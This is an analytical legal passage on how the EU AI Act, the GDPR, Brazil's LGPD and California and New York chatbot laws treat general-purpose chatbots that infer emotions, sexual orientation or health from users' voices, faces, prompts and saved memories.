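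Actual use is the best test of whether an employer's general-purpose model counts as an emotion recognition system. The Commission says "use" includes any misuse, foreseeable or not. An employee also suffers the same harm whether the employer bought an emotion detector or asked a chatbot to infer the employee's emotions. But it is a poor test for providers, because they would learn whether their product was legal only after customers had used it.

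It therefore makes most sense to judge the provider by what it offers and to whom, and the employer by what it does, since that is what each controls. The Commission comes close to this when it applies the ban to providers and deployers "each within their respective responsibilities". A court would have good reason to agree, at least about employers, because the ban would otherwise be very easy to avoid.

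### When the inference is a side effect

A voice assistant at work may infer that an employee is frustrated while helping with something else. The closest guidance is paragraph 270 of the European Commission's guidelines, which excuses systems that monitor crowds or patients and also capture staff, because assessing employees' emotions isn't their "primary objective".

An employer could similarly argue that an assistant's main job is to answer questions, even if it answers more gently when someone sounds stressed. That argument is good if the assistant keeps no record of anyone's mood, but it fails once managers receive a weekly summary of who sounded stressed, because assessing employees has then become a separate objective.

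"Primary" can't simply mean the product's biggest function, because a vendor could then add a mood score for staff to a large office suite and call it secondary. The Commission's examples involve inferences that the deployer can't completely avoid and has no use for. A company that could switch off a mood feature but leaves it on has a weaker case for calling it secondary.

Paragraph 270 also applies only to the ban. The European Commission's 2026 draft on high-risk systems is stricter about uses that involve evaluating people, because evaluation only has to be one of several purposes.

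### General-purpose systems in the high-risk guidelines

Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that says nothing about emotions could still fall under the high-risk rules. If it presents a system as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are within the system's abilities and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

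Under the draft, a voice chatbot sold as an assistant for everything could be both a high-risk emotion recognition system and a high-risk recruitment tool before anyone had used it for either purpose. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market. The Commission says that requiring a person to check the results doesn't change the classification.

This stretches the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use the provider specifies. The Commission notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose, but the draft uses foreseeability to help decide what that purpose includes. The best defence of the draft is that a company advertising a product for everything has in effect specified every use. That defence is less convincing for a company that says only that its chatbot can answer questions.

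The draft also makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a task between several AI tools. The Commission would treat tools, including AI agents, that work together towards a high-risk use as one system. Suppose one tool turns a customer's call into a transcript with notes such as "voice raised", and a chatbot infers from the notes that the customer is furious. The chatbot has received only text, but the two tools together infer emotion from a voice.

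The Commission could still change this after considering comments on the draft. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) gave the deadline for comments as 23 June.

### What usage policies achieve

Developers of general-purpose models publish usage policies that list what customers may not do. A clause against inferring emotions at work mainly helps the developer. It is evidence that the developer didn't intend the use, it meets one of the Commission's expectations, and it gives the developer grounds to close an account. The clause doesn't protect an employer who ignores it, and it normally gives the recorded employee no rights, because the employee isn't a party to the contract.

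Suppose a developer's policy copies the AI Act and forbids inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Customers could still use the chatbot to infer emotions from callers' voices, which is a high-risk use. Under the draft, this policy might keep the developer outside the ban but leave the chatbot in the high-risk category. A policy against inferring emotions from anyone's face or voice would offer the developer more protection, but only if the company's other material was consistent with it. A launch video in which the assistant tells a user "you sound upset" would undermine the policy.

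Technical safeguards are better evidence than terms of use. A developer can train its model not to judge people's moods from photographs and measure how often it refuses. But refusing every such request would also turn away people with good reasons to ask, such as an autistic person who wants help understanding a friend's expression. The developer could instead allow these requests in personal accounts and block them in products it sells for hiring or staff management.

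A developer's ability to act on misuse also depends on how it supplies the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can investigate a complaint and cut off the customer, but one that has released a model for download usually can't see how people use it. The Commission allows for this difference by tying any monitoring to how the provider supplies the system and what information the provider has.

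### When a customer becomes the provider

The workplace ban applies to employers whether they are providers or deployers. The distinction matters more for high-risk systems, because the provider has most of the duties. Under Article 25, a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, by substantially modifying it, or by changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems.

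Suppose a hotel chain instructs a general voice chatbot to rate every caller's anger, although the chatbot's developer has clearly excluded emotion recognition. The chain has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider of the resulting system. From 2 December 2027, it would have to manage the system's risks and keep technical documentation, despite knowing little about how the model works. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate and share information, but not if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy with a clear prohibition of this kind could therefore leave the chain with a provider's duties and little help in meeting them.

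This rule on changing a system's purpose applies only if the system wasn't already high-risk. If the developer had sold the same chatbot as suitable for everything, it might have been high-risk from the start under the European Commission's draft. The developer would then have the provider's duties, and the hotel chain would be an ordinary deployer. Developers therefore have a strong reason to state clearly which uses they exclude, and customers have a reason to read those exclusions.

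It is unclear how much a customer must do to change a system's purpose. A standing instruction to score every call should be enough. A manager who asks once whether a caller sounded angry has also used the chatbot for a new purpose, but it would be odd to require technical documentation for a single question. The case is clearer when a company retrains someone else's generative system and puts it into service under its own name, because the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

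### Four cases

The table shows how the choice between purpose, capability and use affects four cases, each involving a general-purpose product. It follows the Commission's view that the emotion rules cover only biometric data, and assumes the product's answer is an emotion, such as "angry". The job applicant's case has two rows, one for the recording and one for the transcript.

| Case | Provider's purpose decides | Capability is enough | Actual use decides |
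|---|---|---|---|
| An employer asks a chatbot to assess a recording of an applicant | Outside the ban, unless the provider offers this use | Banned for the employer, and for a provider that sells the chatbot for hiring | Banned for the employer |
| The employer gives the chatbot a transcript instead | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| An employer sets up a voice assistant to score call-centre staff | Banned if the set-up makes the employer a provider | Banned for the employer, and for a provider that sells the assistant for managing staff | Banned for the employer |
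| A companion app adapts to its user's tone of voice | High-risk if the provider intends it to infer emotions | High-risk | High-risk if the app does infer emotions |
| A private user asks a chatbot about the mood of someone in a photograph | High-risk only if the provider offers this use | High-risk | No duties for the user |

#### The job applicant

An employer who gives the recording to a chatbot would have a weak defence in arguing that the developer never meant the chatbot to be an emotion recognition system, because the Commission counts misuse as use. The employer would do better to argue that "emotionally unstable" isn't an emotion, or that the chatbot analysed only the applicant's words, not the voice. The developer is probably safe if it excluded such uses and didn't know about this one.

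Whether the test is purpose, capability or use makes no difference for the transcript, because the employer hasn't given the chatbot any biometric data. The choice would matter if a court read the ban literally and applied it to text. A capability test would then be even broader than it is now, because any chatbot can guess at emotions from text.

The applicant with the transcript may still get some protection from the high-risk rules on recruitment, which don't require biometric data. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that sorts CVs. A general chatbot could fall into this category if its developer offers it for hiring or markets it too broadly, or if the employer changes its purpose. The high-risk duties would also apply to using the recording, unless the ban already made that illegal.

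#### The call-centre staff

Suppose a call centre instructs a general voice assistant to score how cheerful each employee sounds. If the call centre puts the resulting tool into service under its own name, it may be the provider as well as the deployer, and its own purpose would then count. The tool would then be banned even under the test most favourable to employers. Paragraph 270 wouldn't help the call centre, because the tool's whole purpose is to assess employees.

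#### The companion app

The workplace ban doesn't apply to a companion app that people use at home. It would probably apply if an employer gave the app to its staff to monitor their wellbeing and the app inferred their emotions from their voices. An app used at home could still be a high-risk emotion recognition system, but not if the user only types.

Whether a voice app counts as an emotion recognition system may depend on how it works. An app that runs a separate emotion detector and passes the label "sad" to a chatbot is clearly inferring an emotion. Another app might use a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. That model may respond softly to a trembling voice because it learned from similar conversations, without ever producing an emotion label.

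Adapting in this way may not count as "inferring" an emotion, because such an app doesn't report a result to anyone, unlike the mood-monitoring smart watch in the Commission's draft. An authority could test the app by playing it the same sentence in a cheerful voice and a tearful one. If the app offered comfort only after the tearful version, its provider would struggle to deny that the app responds to emotion, especially if the provider had advertised the app as empathetic. Horiuchi's proposed rule is clearer. It covers immediate adaptation even if the system stores no result, as long as the system treats something it has derived as evidence of how the person feels.

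#### The person in the photograph

Someone who asks a chatbot about a friend's mood for personal reasons has no duties under the Act, but the chatbot's provider might. The European Commission gives the example of an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately. The user is exempt, but the system remains high-risk and its provider must comply with the Act. This example differs from a chatbot that can describe any picture, because the system's provider intends it to recognise emotions. The difference disappears if the chatbot's provider promotes it as a way to judge moods, or if the draft's approach to broad marketing applies.

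Whether the chatbot infers an emotion from the man's face also depends on its answer. "He is smiling" only describes his expression, and a guess about his emotion based only on the funeral around him doesn't use his face.

If a manager uploads a photograph of a team meeting to a chatbot and asks who looks unhappy, the employer is using the chatbot to infer workers' emotions from their faces. This is no longer private use, and on the best reading of the ban it is illegal.

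### Duties on the model itself

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. These providers must generally document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. None of these duties specifically concerns emotions, but the information for other companies should cover the model's capabilities and limitations. A provider could therefore use it to warn a customer such as the hotel chain that the model is poor at judging emotion from voices.

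Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm linked to a model's most advanced capabilities. These can include harm to fundamental rights. One employer's score for one applicant is far too small to qualify, but a model that inferred millions of users' insecurities and used them to change how people vote might well.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The version published in July 2025 named four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the most closely related to inferring mental states, because a model that can work out what someone fears can choose its arguments accordingly. But the code addresses large-scale manipulation rather than the inference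 itself, so a provider could control that risk well even if its model often misjudged people's moods.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires providers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Providers must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer that identified emotional manipulation as a systemic risk would need to know who owned that risk, but that assignment wouldn't determine whether the model may tell a manager that an employee sounds angry.

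Measures built into a model can still affect many products at once. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission says that providers may mark AI-generated content at the level of the model as part of reducing systemic risk. A developer could similarly train a model not to infer emotions from faces or voices. The Commission doesn't suggest this in its discussion of marking, and such training could also block medical and accessibility uses that the Act allows.

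## Data-protection law applied to a model that infers as it answers

The GDPR applies to a chatbot whatever its purpose, so arguments about a general-purpose product's status under the AI Act matter much less here. The GDPR is hard to apply because one short conversation involves several separate uses of personal data, and a company may be able to justify only some of them.

Suppose a woman in an EU country asks a chatbot for a quiet place to spend a week with her wife, and adds that she has hardly slept for months. The chatbot recommends hotels far from any nightlife, leaves out countries that criminalise gay sex and avoids overnight flights. Its answer doesn't mention her orientation or health. It then saves a note for later chats: "Married to a woman. Trouble sleeping."

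The table applies if she has a personal account with the company that built both the model and the chatbot. If her employer supplied the chatbot for work, the employer would usually be the controller instead.

| Stage | Personal data? | Special-category data? | Controller | Most plausible exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Almost certainly some | The developer | Data that people clearly made public themselves |
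| Model weights | Disputed | Disputed | The developer, and possibly others who run the model | None that clearly fits |
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | The chatbot company | Explicit consent, for her own data |
| Internal representation | Probably, if it affects the answer | Unsettled | The chatbot company | Explicit consent |
| Answer | Yes | Yes, if it reveals her orientation or health | The chatbot company | Explicit consent |
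| Saved memory | Yes | Yes | The chatbot company | Explicit consent |
| Advertising | Yes | Yes, if it draws on either fact | The chatbot company, and possibly advertisers | Explicit consent, unless another law bans the advert |
| Safety checks | Yes | Yes, if they scan the whole message | The chatbot company | Explicit consent, or a law requiring the check |

### Posts in the training data

The woman's data may have been used to train the model long before she used the chatbot, for instance if she had described her wedding on a public forum. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a consultation draft from July 2026, generally treat the developer as the controller if it hires another firm to collect such posts on its instructions. If the developer reuses a dataset that someone else has already scraped, the developer and the scraper are normally each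 responsible for their own part of the processing.

Her post reveals her sexual orientation, but she has probably made that fact public herself, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9. The exception doesn't cover what the post reveals about her wife, or what a friend posted about them both. Since one sensitive item can bring all the data it can't be separated from under the prohibition, a developer that scrapes billions of pages can hardly avoid Article 9.

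In May 2025, a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused. It accepted that the dataset would contain special-category data, and that the exception to the prohibition on processing such data covers only what users publish about themselves. For data about anyone else, it held that the prohibition applies only once that person asks for the data to be removed.

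The Cologne court borrowed this idea from *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 9 to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Cologne judges acknowledged later rulings that a company's aim doesn't matter, but distinguished them because they concerned personalised adverts and pharmacy orders. They also reasoned that EU lawmakers can't have meant Article 9 to make training impossible, because those lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that models need enormous amounts of data.

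The comparison with search engines is weak. People can search for their own name and see what comes up, but they have no easy way to learn that a friend's post is in a training set. A search engine can also drop a link, while deleting a post from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The court admitted that deleting data later has limited effect, but thought the risk of concrete harm was small, partly because the posts were already public.

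For ordinary personal data, the court accepted Meta's legitimate interests as the legal basis for training. It found that users could expect Meta to train AI only on posts made from 26 June 2024, after it had announced its plans, but that the chance to object was enough protection for older posts. The court's answer on Article 9 is provisional because the judges couldn't refer the question to the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig refused a similar request because it wasn't urgent.

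The EDPB also draws on the search engine ruling, but it expects developers to do much more than wait for requests. The sensitive data must be incidental, the developer must be unable to tell reliably in advance what it will collect, and the processing must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. Under the draft, each developer must show that its training meets this last condition. The developer must also filter sources beforehand, delete any sensitive data it finds, test whether people can extract such data from the model, and monitor and filter the chatbot's output.

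Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what data they have collected and that models can't easily unlearn it, but objects that the requirements don't always account for those limits.

The EDPB's draft doesn't cover a company's own data, such as its users' chats. Meta told Facebook users in 2025 that it would train on their interactions with its AI features as well as their public posts. Users haven't made their private chats public, and failing to opt out isn't explicit consent, so a company that trains on the woman's chat about her holiday plans has a weaker case under Article 9 than one that trains on her forum post.

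### Do the weights contain personal data?

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) takes the view that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data of any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

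Hamburg's data protection authority had argued the opposite five months earlier (Hamburg DPA, 2024). Its discussion paper describes how a language model breaks text into tokens, often fragments of words, rather than taking in whole sentences. Its first conclusion is that storing a language model isn't processing, because the model holds no personal data (poklaszlo, 2024, *Do large language models store personal data?*). On this view, people still have rights over what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, including access, deletion and correction (Digital Policy Alert, *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*).

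The fact that a model stores tokens rather than readable sentences does not show that it is anonymous. A compressed medical record has no readable sentences either, but compression does not make it anonymous. Anonymity depends on whether someone can recover the information. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has noted that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

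The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It compares the prompt to a key, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that brings the information out. This fits the GDPR's definition of personal data well. A model that can give a head of government's date of birth contains personal data about that politician, but may contain nothing recoverable about a woman who posted once about her wedding. Under the EDPB's test, however, the politician's data are enough to stop the model from being anonymous.

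The model's ability to conclude that a woman with a wife is probably gay or bisexual is different, because that is general knowledge. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a consultation draft, use the example of a bank that learns from anonymised records which kinds of borrowers tend to default. When the bank applies the pattern to a new applicant, its prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the anonymised records do not become personal data.

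For harder cases, the draft suggests producing the data with and without one person's records and checking whether the inference about that person still works. If it works without them, it comes from knowledge about people in general. No one is going to retrain a frontier model to find out what one wedding post contributed, but the test is unnecessary for a clue as obvious as "my wife".

Whether a model's weights contain personal data affects companies that build on other companies' models. Under the EDPB's opinion, a travel agency that runs another company's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and check more carefully if its own use is risky. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect the agency's later use.

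The opinion leaves Article 9 out of its analysis. If someone can extract a private individual's sexual orientation from a model, it is hard to see which of the article's exceptions would let a company keep the model's weights. Hamburg's view avoids that problem, which may explain some of its appeal to developers.

### The prompt and the absent wife

The woman's message is personal data because the company can link it to her account. "My wife" reveals her orientation once the company knows or infers that she is a woman. If the model mistakes her for a man, it will wrongly infer that she is straight, and that inference is also data about her sexual orientation.

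Her insomnia is probably health data. In *Lindqvist*, a Swedish case from 2003, the Court of Justice held that a web page's mention of a colleague's injured foot and part-time sick leave was health data. Months without proper sleep are at least as closely connected to health, although one bad night caused by noisy neighbours probably isn't.

If she had connected a sleep tracker, its heart-rate readings might be health data before the model inferred anything. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, say the same of systems that infer emotion from bodily signals, and argue that analysing the sentiment of a text normally involves no special-category data. They go too far in concluding that inferred emotion data are never special-category data, because some labels, such as "depressed", also describe a person's health.

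The woman has no duties under the GDPR when she tells a chatbot about her wife, because the household exemption covers people who handle personal data for purely personal reasons. She would lose the exemption if she published her wife's details or were planning the trip as a travel agent. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the chatbot.

The company needs an exception under Article 9, and the obvious one is explicit consent. That has to be a clear statement that the person agrees to a specific use, so typing something sensitive doesn't count. The company can ask the user for that statement when she signs up, but it can't get her wife's consent that way.

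A strict reading of Article 9 could make it illegal for a chatbot to answer someone who asks how to help a depressed husband. Email companies have faced much the same problem for decades, and regulators haven't tried to stop people from writing about their relatives. A court could extend the search engine ruling to prompts, or treat the company as merely carrying out the user's wishes. The second approach fits a company that answers and then deletes the message better than one that decides to keep and reuse it.

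The GDPR also normally requires companies to inform people whose data they get from someone else. Contacting every spouse, boss and ex mentioned in a chat would be impractical, and would often reveal the chat. The law makes an exception when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB warns companies outside research and archiving not to rely on it routinely.

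### A guess that nobody writes down

While the model writes its answer, the numbers passing through its layers may represent something like "a woman married to a woman". A company could argue that this doesn't count as processing sensitive data, because nobody asked for the inference, no employee can read it and the numbers are soon discarded.

Processing data only briefly is a poor defence, because the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data and sets no minimum time. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar approach in 2018, when it held that police cameras that scan number plates interfere with a driver's rights even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate at once.

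The fact that employees can't read the numbers also isn't decisive, because the EDPB's opinion accepts that information can relate to someone even if only software can interpret it. But the numbers must still be information about that person. Researchers have predicted users' attributes from a model's internal numbers, but Garg showed that predictions from the wording of the same chats were nearly as good.

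Under the *Meta* ruling, the company can't defend itself by arguing that it wasn't trying to learn anyone's orientation or that its guess may be wrong. But the case concerned people's visits to websites, and the court had no reason to consider whether a pattern of numbers inside a model is information about a person, so the ruling doesn't settle that question.

The dispute changes little for the woman who mentions her wife, because her message already contains the sensitive facts. It matters more for a man who never mentions a partner. Suppose the model infers from his phrasing and interests that he is probably gay, and so suggests different resorts. Under *OT*, data are sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. As models get better at deduction, that test could cover almost any long message, and a court would surely look for a limit.

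The EDPB accepts in its anonymisation guidelines that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Effect counts only if there is a concrete possibility that someone will treat the person differently because of the information. If a model's guess about a man's orientation changes which resorts he sees, he has a good argument that the guess is personal data about his orientation. His argument is much weaker if the guess changes nothing. The EDPB doesn't apply this reasoning to a model's internal numbers, and the *Meta* ruling could support a stricter rule.

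It would be difficult to prove that a guess about the man's sexual orientation affected the answer. A regulator could change the suspected clues in his messages and compare the answers, but a different answer might reflect his interest in nightlife instead. The case would be easy only if the company itself ran a classifier on the model's internal numbers and logged a result such as "probably gay: 80%".

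### False answers and the cases against chatbot companies

The chatbot's answer to the woman is also personal data if it is about her or tailored to her. "These resorts are popular with lesbian couples" clearly reveals something about her to anyone who sees the screen, while a list of quiet hotels reveals much less, even if the same inference produced it.

Answers about other people can do more harm. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his sons. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. A warning that chatbots make mistakes does little to help Holmen, because his neighbours might still believe the answer.

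Regulators' decisions against chatbot companies have mostly concerned more basic failings. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika, a companion chatbot. It found that Luka hadn't identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age checks. People tell companion chatbots about their moods and relationships, so the sensitive-data question is especially relevant to Replika, but those findings would also apply to apps that handle much less intimate information.

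The same authority had fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been transparent with users. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, along with an order to run a public awareness campaign, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court ruled this way because it decided Italy's authority had no jurisdiction over OpenAI, not because it found that the company had complied with the law.

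None of this settles whether a company's model may silently infer a user's sexual orientation. The Italian fines concerned how companies collected data and what they told people. Regulators can check both from documents, but an inference inside a model is much harder to investigate.

### What the assistant remembers

The saved note, "Married to a woman. Trouble sleeping", is the clearest case in the example. It is a readable record about the woman's orientation and health, linked to an account, and it is also about her wife. The company designed the memory feature and decides how it works, so the company will normally be the controller even if the woman can switch the feature off.

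A memory feature that is on by default doesn't meet the standard for explicit consent. The company could ask before saving anything sensitive and say clearly what it will keep and why. Few conversations produce many facts that are both worth keeping and covered by Article 9, so the requests shouldn't be frequent enough to tire people.

Often the company doesn't need to keep the sensitive fact. The GDPR requires companies to keep only the data they need, and a note that the woman "prefers quiet hotels and daytime flights" would improve her next holiday nearly as much as a note about her insomnia. But if she wants the chatbot to keep leaving out countries where she and her wife could be arrested, it has to store something that reveals her sexual orientation.

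A saved inference can also outlast the situation that produced it. The woman may be sleeping well by April, but a model that rereads its own note may still treat her as ill.

### Adverts and safety checks

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose adverts and other content, though not at first in the EU. It said it wouldn't choose adverts based on conversations about subjects such as religion, health or sexual orientation.

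That exclusion is hard to apply. The woman's conversation is about travel. An advert for a honeymoon resort aimed at women couples would plainly use her orientation, but a system could also learn that people who write like her click on certain resorts, without ever labelling her orientation. The company's lack of intent wouldn't excuse it under *Meta*, and the court has held that speaking publicly about being gay doesn't make all other data about that person's orientation available for advertising.

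The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show adverts based on profiling that uses special-category data, even with the user's explicit consent. A social network can't use the fact that the woman has a wife, learned from her chat, to choose adverts for her feed. It is less clear whether the ban covers adverts inside a private chat, because the law defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public.

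Companies also scan chats for misuse. The EDPB accepts that improving threat detection can be a legitimate interest, but a legitimate interest justifies using only ordinary data. Using sensitive data requires an exception. The exception for protecting someone's life applies when the person is incapable of consenting, and the exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. A company that scans the woman's message on its own initiative therefore needs her explicit consent to use the sensitive parts. If a law requires the scan, the company may not need her consent.

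### Seeing and correcting an inference

People can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. Under the EDPB's guidance, this includes inferred data, such as a credit score or the result of a health assessment, so the woman can ask for the note about her sleep as well as her own messages. The separate right to take data to another company covers only what people provided themselves, so it may not cover the inferences about her.

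The right of access can't do much about an inference that existed for two seconds. By the time the person it concerns asks for a copy, the inference is gone, and under Recital 64 of the GDPR a company shouldn't keep personal data only to be able to answer possible requests. So even if the GDPR covers the inference, deleting it promptly is good practice and also very effectively prevents anyone from ever seeing it.

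The company can easily correct a saved memory by changing "husband" to "wife". A judgment such as "seems anxious" is harder to correct because the woman it describes and the company may disagree. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were personal data about the candidate, but that the candidate couldn't use data-protection law to correct his answers after the exam. So the law covers opinions, but the right to correct them depends on their purpose. A company could delete the judgment or record her objection beside it.

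Correction is hardest when the mistake comes from the weights. The company can block an answer about Holmen's sons without being able to find the weights that produced it. In Hamburg's view, the company has to deal only with the output. In the EDPB's view, the weights may still contain his personal data, which a filter would hide but not remove. The wife has the same rights as the woman, but she would first have to learn that the note exists, and the company would have to give her a copy without revealing her partner's private chats.

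### The proposed exception for AI

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that remain in the development or operation of AI despite efforts to keep them out. Companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would instead have to stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other people.

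This would largely solve the problem of the wedding post. A developer that had filtered its sources but missed the post could keep its model without having to argue that training resembles a search engine. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported both this change and a proposed Article 88c on using legitimate interests as a basis for developing and running AI.

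The exception is much less certain to cover the woman's prompt. It refers to operating AI as well as developing it, but it is meant for data that get in unintentionally, and the provider of a chatbot that invites people to describe their lives can expect to receive information about their health. The exception would be a weak justification for the saved note, because the system itself wrote the note. The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list a call for more clarity on the exception's scope, which seems reasonable given how much could depend on the word "operation".

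*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, published by ztfr.eu, reports that the member states rejected Article 88c. It also points out that the right to object is largely theoretical once a model has learned from someone's data. The member states' negotiating position includes provisions on sensitive data in AI training, but these still need Parliament's agreement, so no exception for such data exists yet.

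### The same chat in Brazil

In July 2024, almost a year before the Cologne court's decision, Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train generative AI, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day of delay. Its concerns included poor information for users, obstacles to objecting and the use of children's data. It also criticized Meta for relying on legitimate interests, which the LGPD doesn't accept as a legal basis for processing sensitive data.

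The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and leave out data from accounts of people under 18. So Meta could train on adults' posts in both places, but in Brazil the regulator stopped the training before negotiating the conditions.

The LGPD is stricter than the GDPR about the wedding post in one respect, because its rules on sensitive data have no exception for facts that people have made public themselves. It waives the consent requirement for public data only when the data aren't sensitive. A Brazilian developer might respond that sexual orientation isn't on the law's list of sensitive data, or that training on a wedding post is unlikely to harm anyone.

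The possible-harm condition could also distinguish between stages of processing that the GDPR treats alike. Recommending a quiet hotel to a woman who mentions her wife doesn't harm her, so the company could argue that the reference to her wife is ordinary data at that point. Keeping a note of it for years is riskier, because a relative who borrows her phone might read it. Her insomnia, however, is sensitive data under the LGPD from the moment she types it, because she described her own health.

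## Laws that require AI services to detect distress

Suppose the woman who told a chatbot about her insomnia later writes that her wife would be better off without her. In the EU, the company needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR before its software may infer that she is suicidal. In California and New York, some chatbot companies must have a system for detecting such messages and referring users to a crisis line. China's rules also address emotional dependence on the chatbot.

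### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to stop it producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or mention harming themselves. The law doesn't directly order companies to detect these statements, but they need to do so to make the referrals. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how they detect suicidal thoughts and how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. They must measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", which the law doesn't define. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

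California's law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The definition is in effect a capability test, the kind of test that fits the AI Act's emotion rules poorly.

A second law, signed in September 2026, adds duties towards children, most of which start on 1 July 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's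 or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher instead writes that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company that notifies a parent must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

Adam's Law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. A company must judge whether a child is about to attempt suicide while its chatbot avoids diagnosing depression. It can do both because judging immediate danger doesn't require naming an illness, but it would have to be careful about how the chatbot explained that judgment to the child.

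### New York

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Unlike California's law, it explicitly requires detection. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires providers to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" and to refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

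AGORA's full text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the provider of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that the law doesn't apply. The law's definition of "emotional recognition algorithms" includes software that analyses text, as well as voices, faces and gait, whereas the AI Act's emotion rules cover only biometric data. But the New York law uses the term only to help define a companion, and doesn't require companies to analyse anyone's voice.

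*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that the governor signed another law on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers nearly any chatbot that holds a conversation. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not ask minors unprompted questions about their emotions. It also may not use information about their mental health that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The same limits apply to adults until the company has checked their age. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

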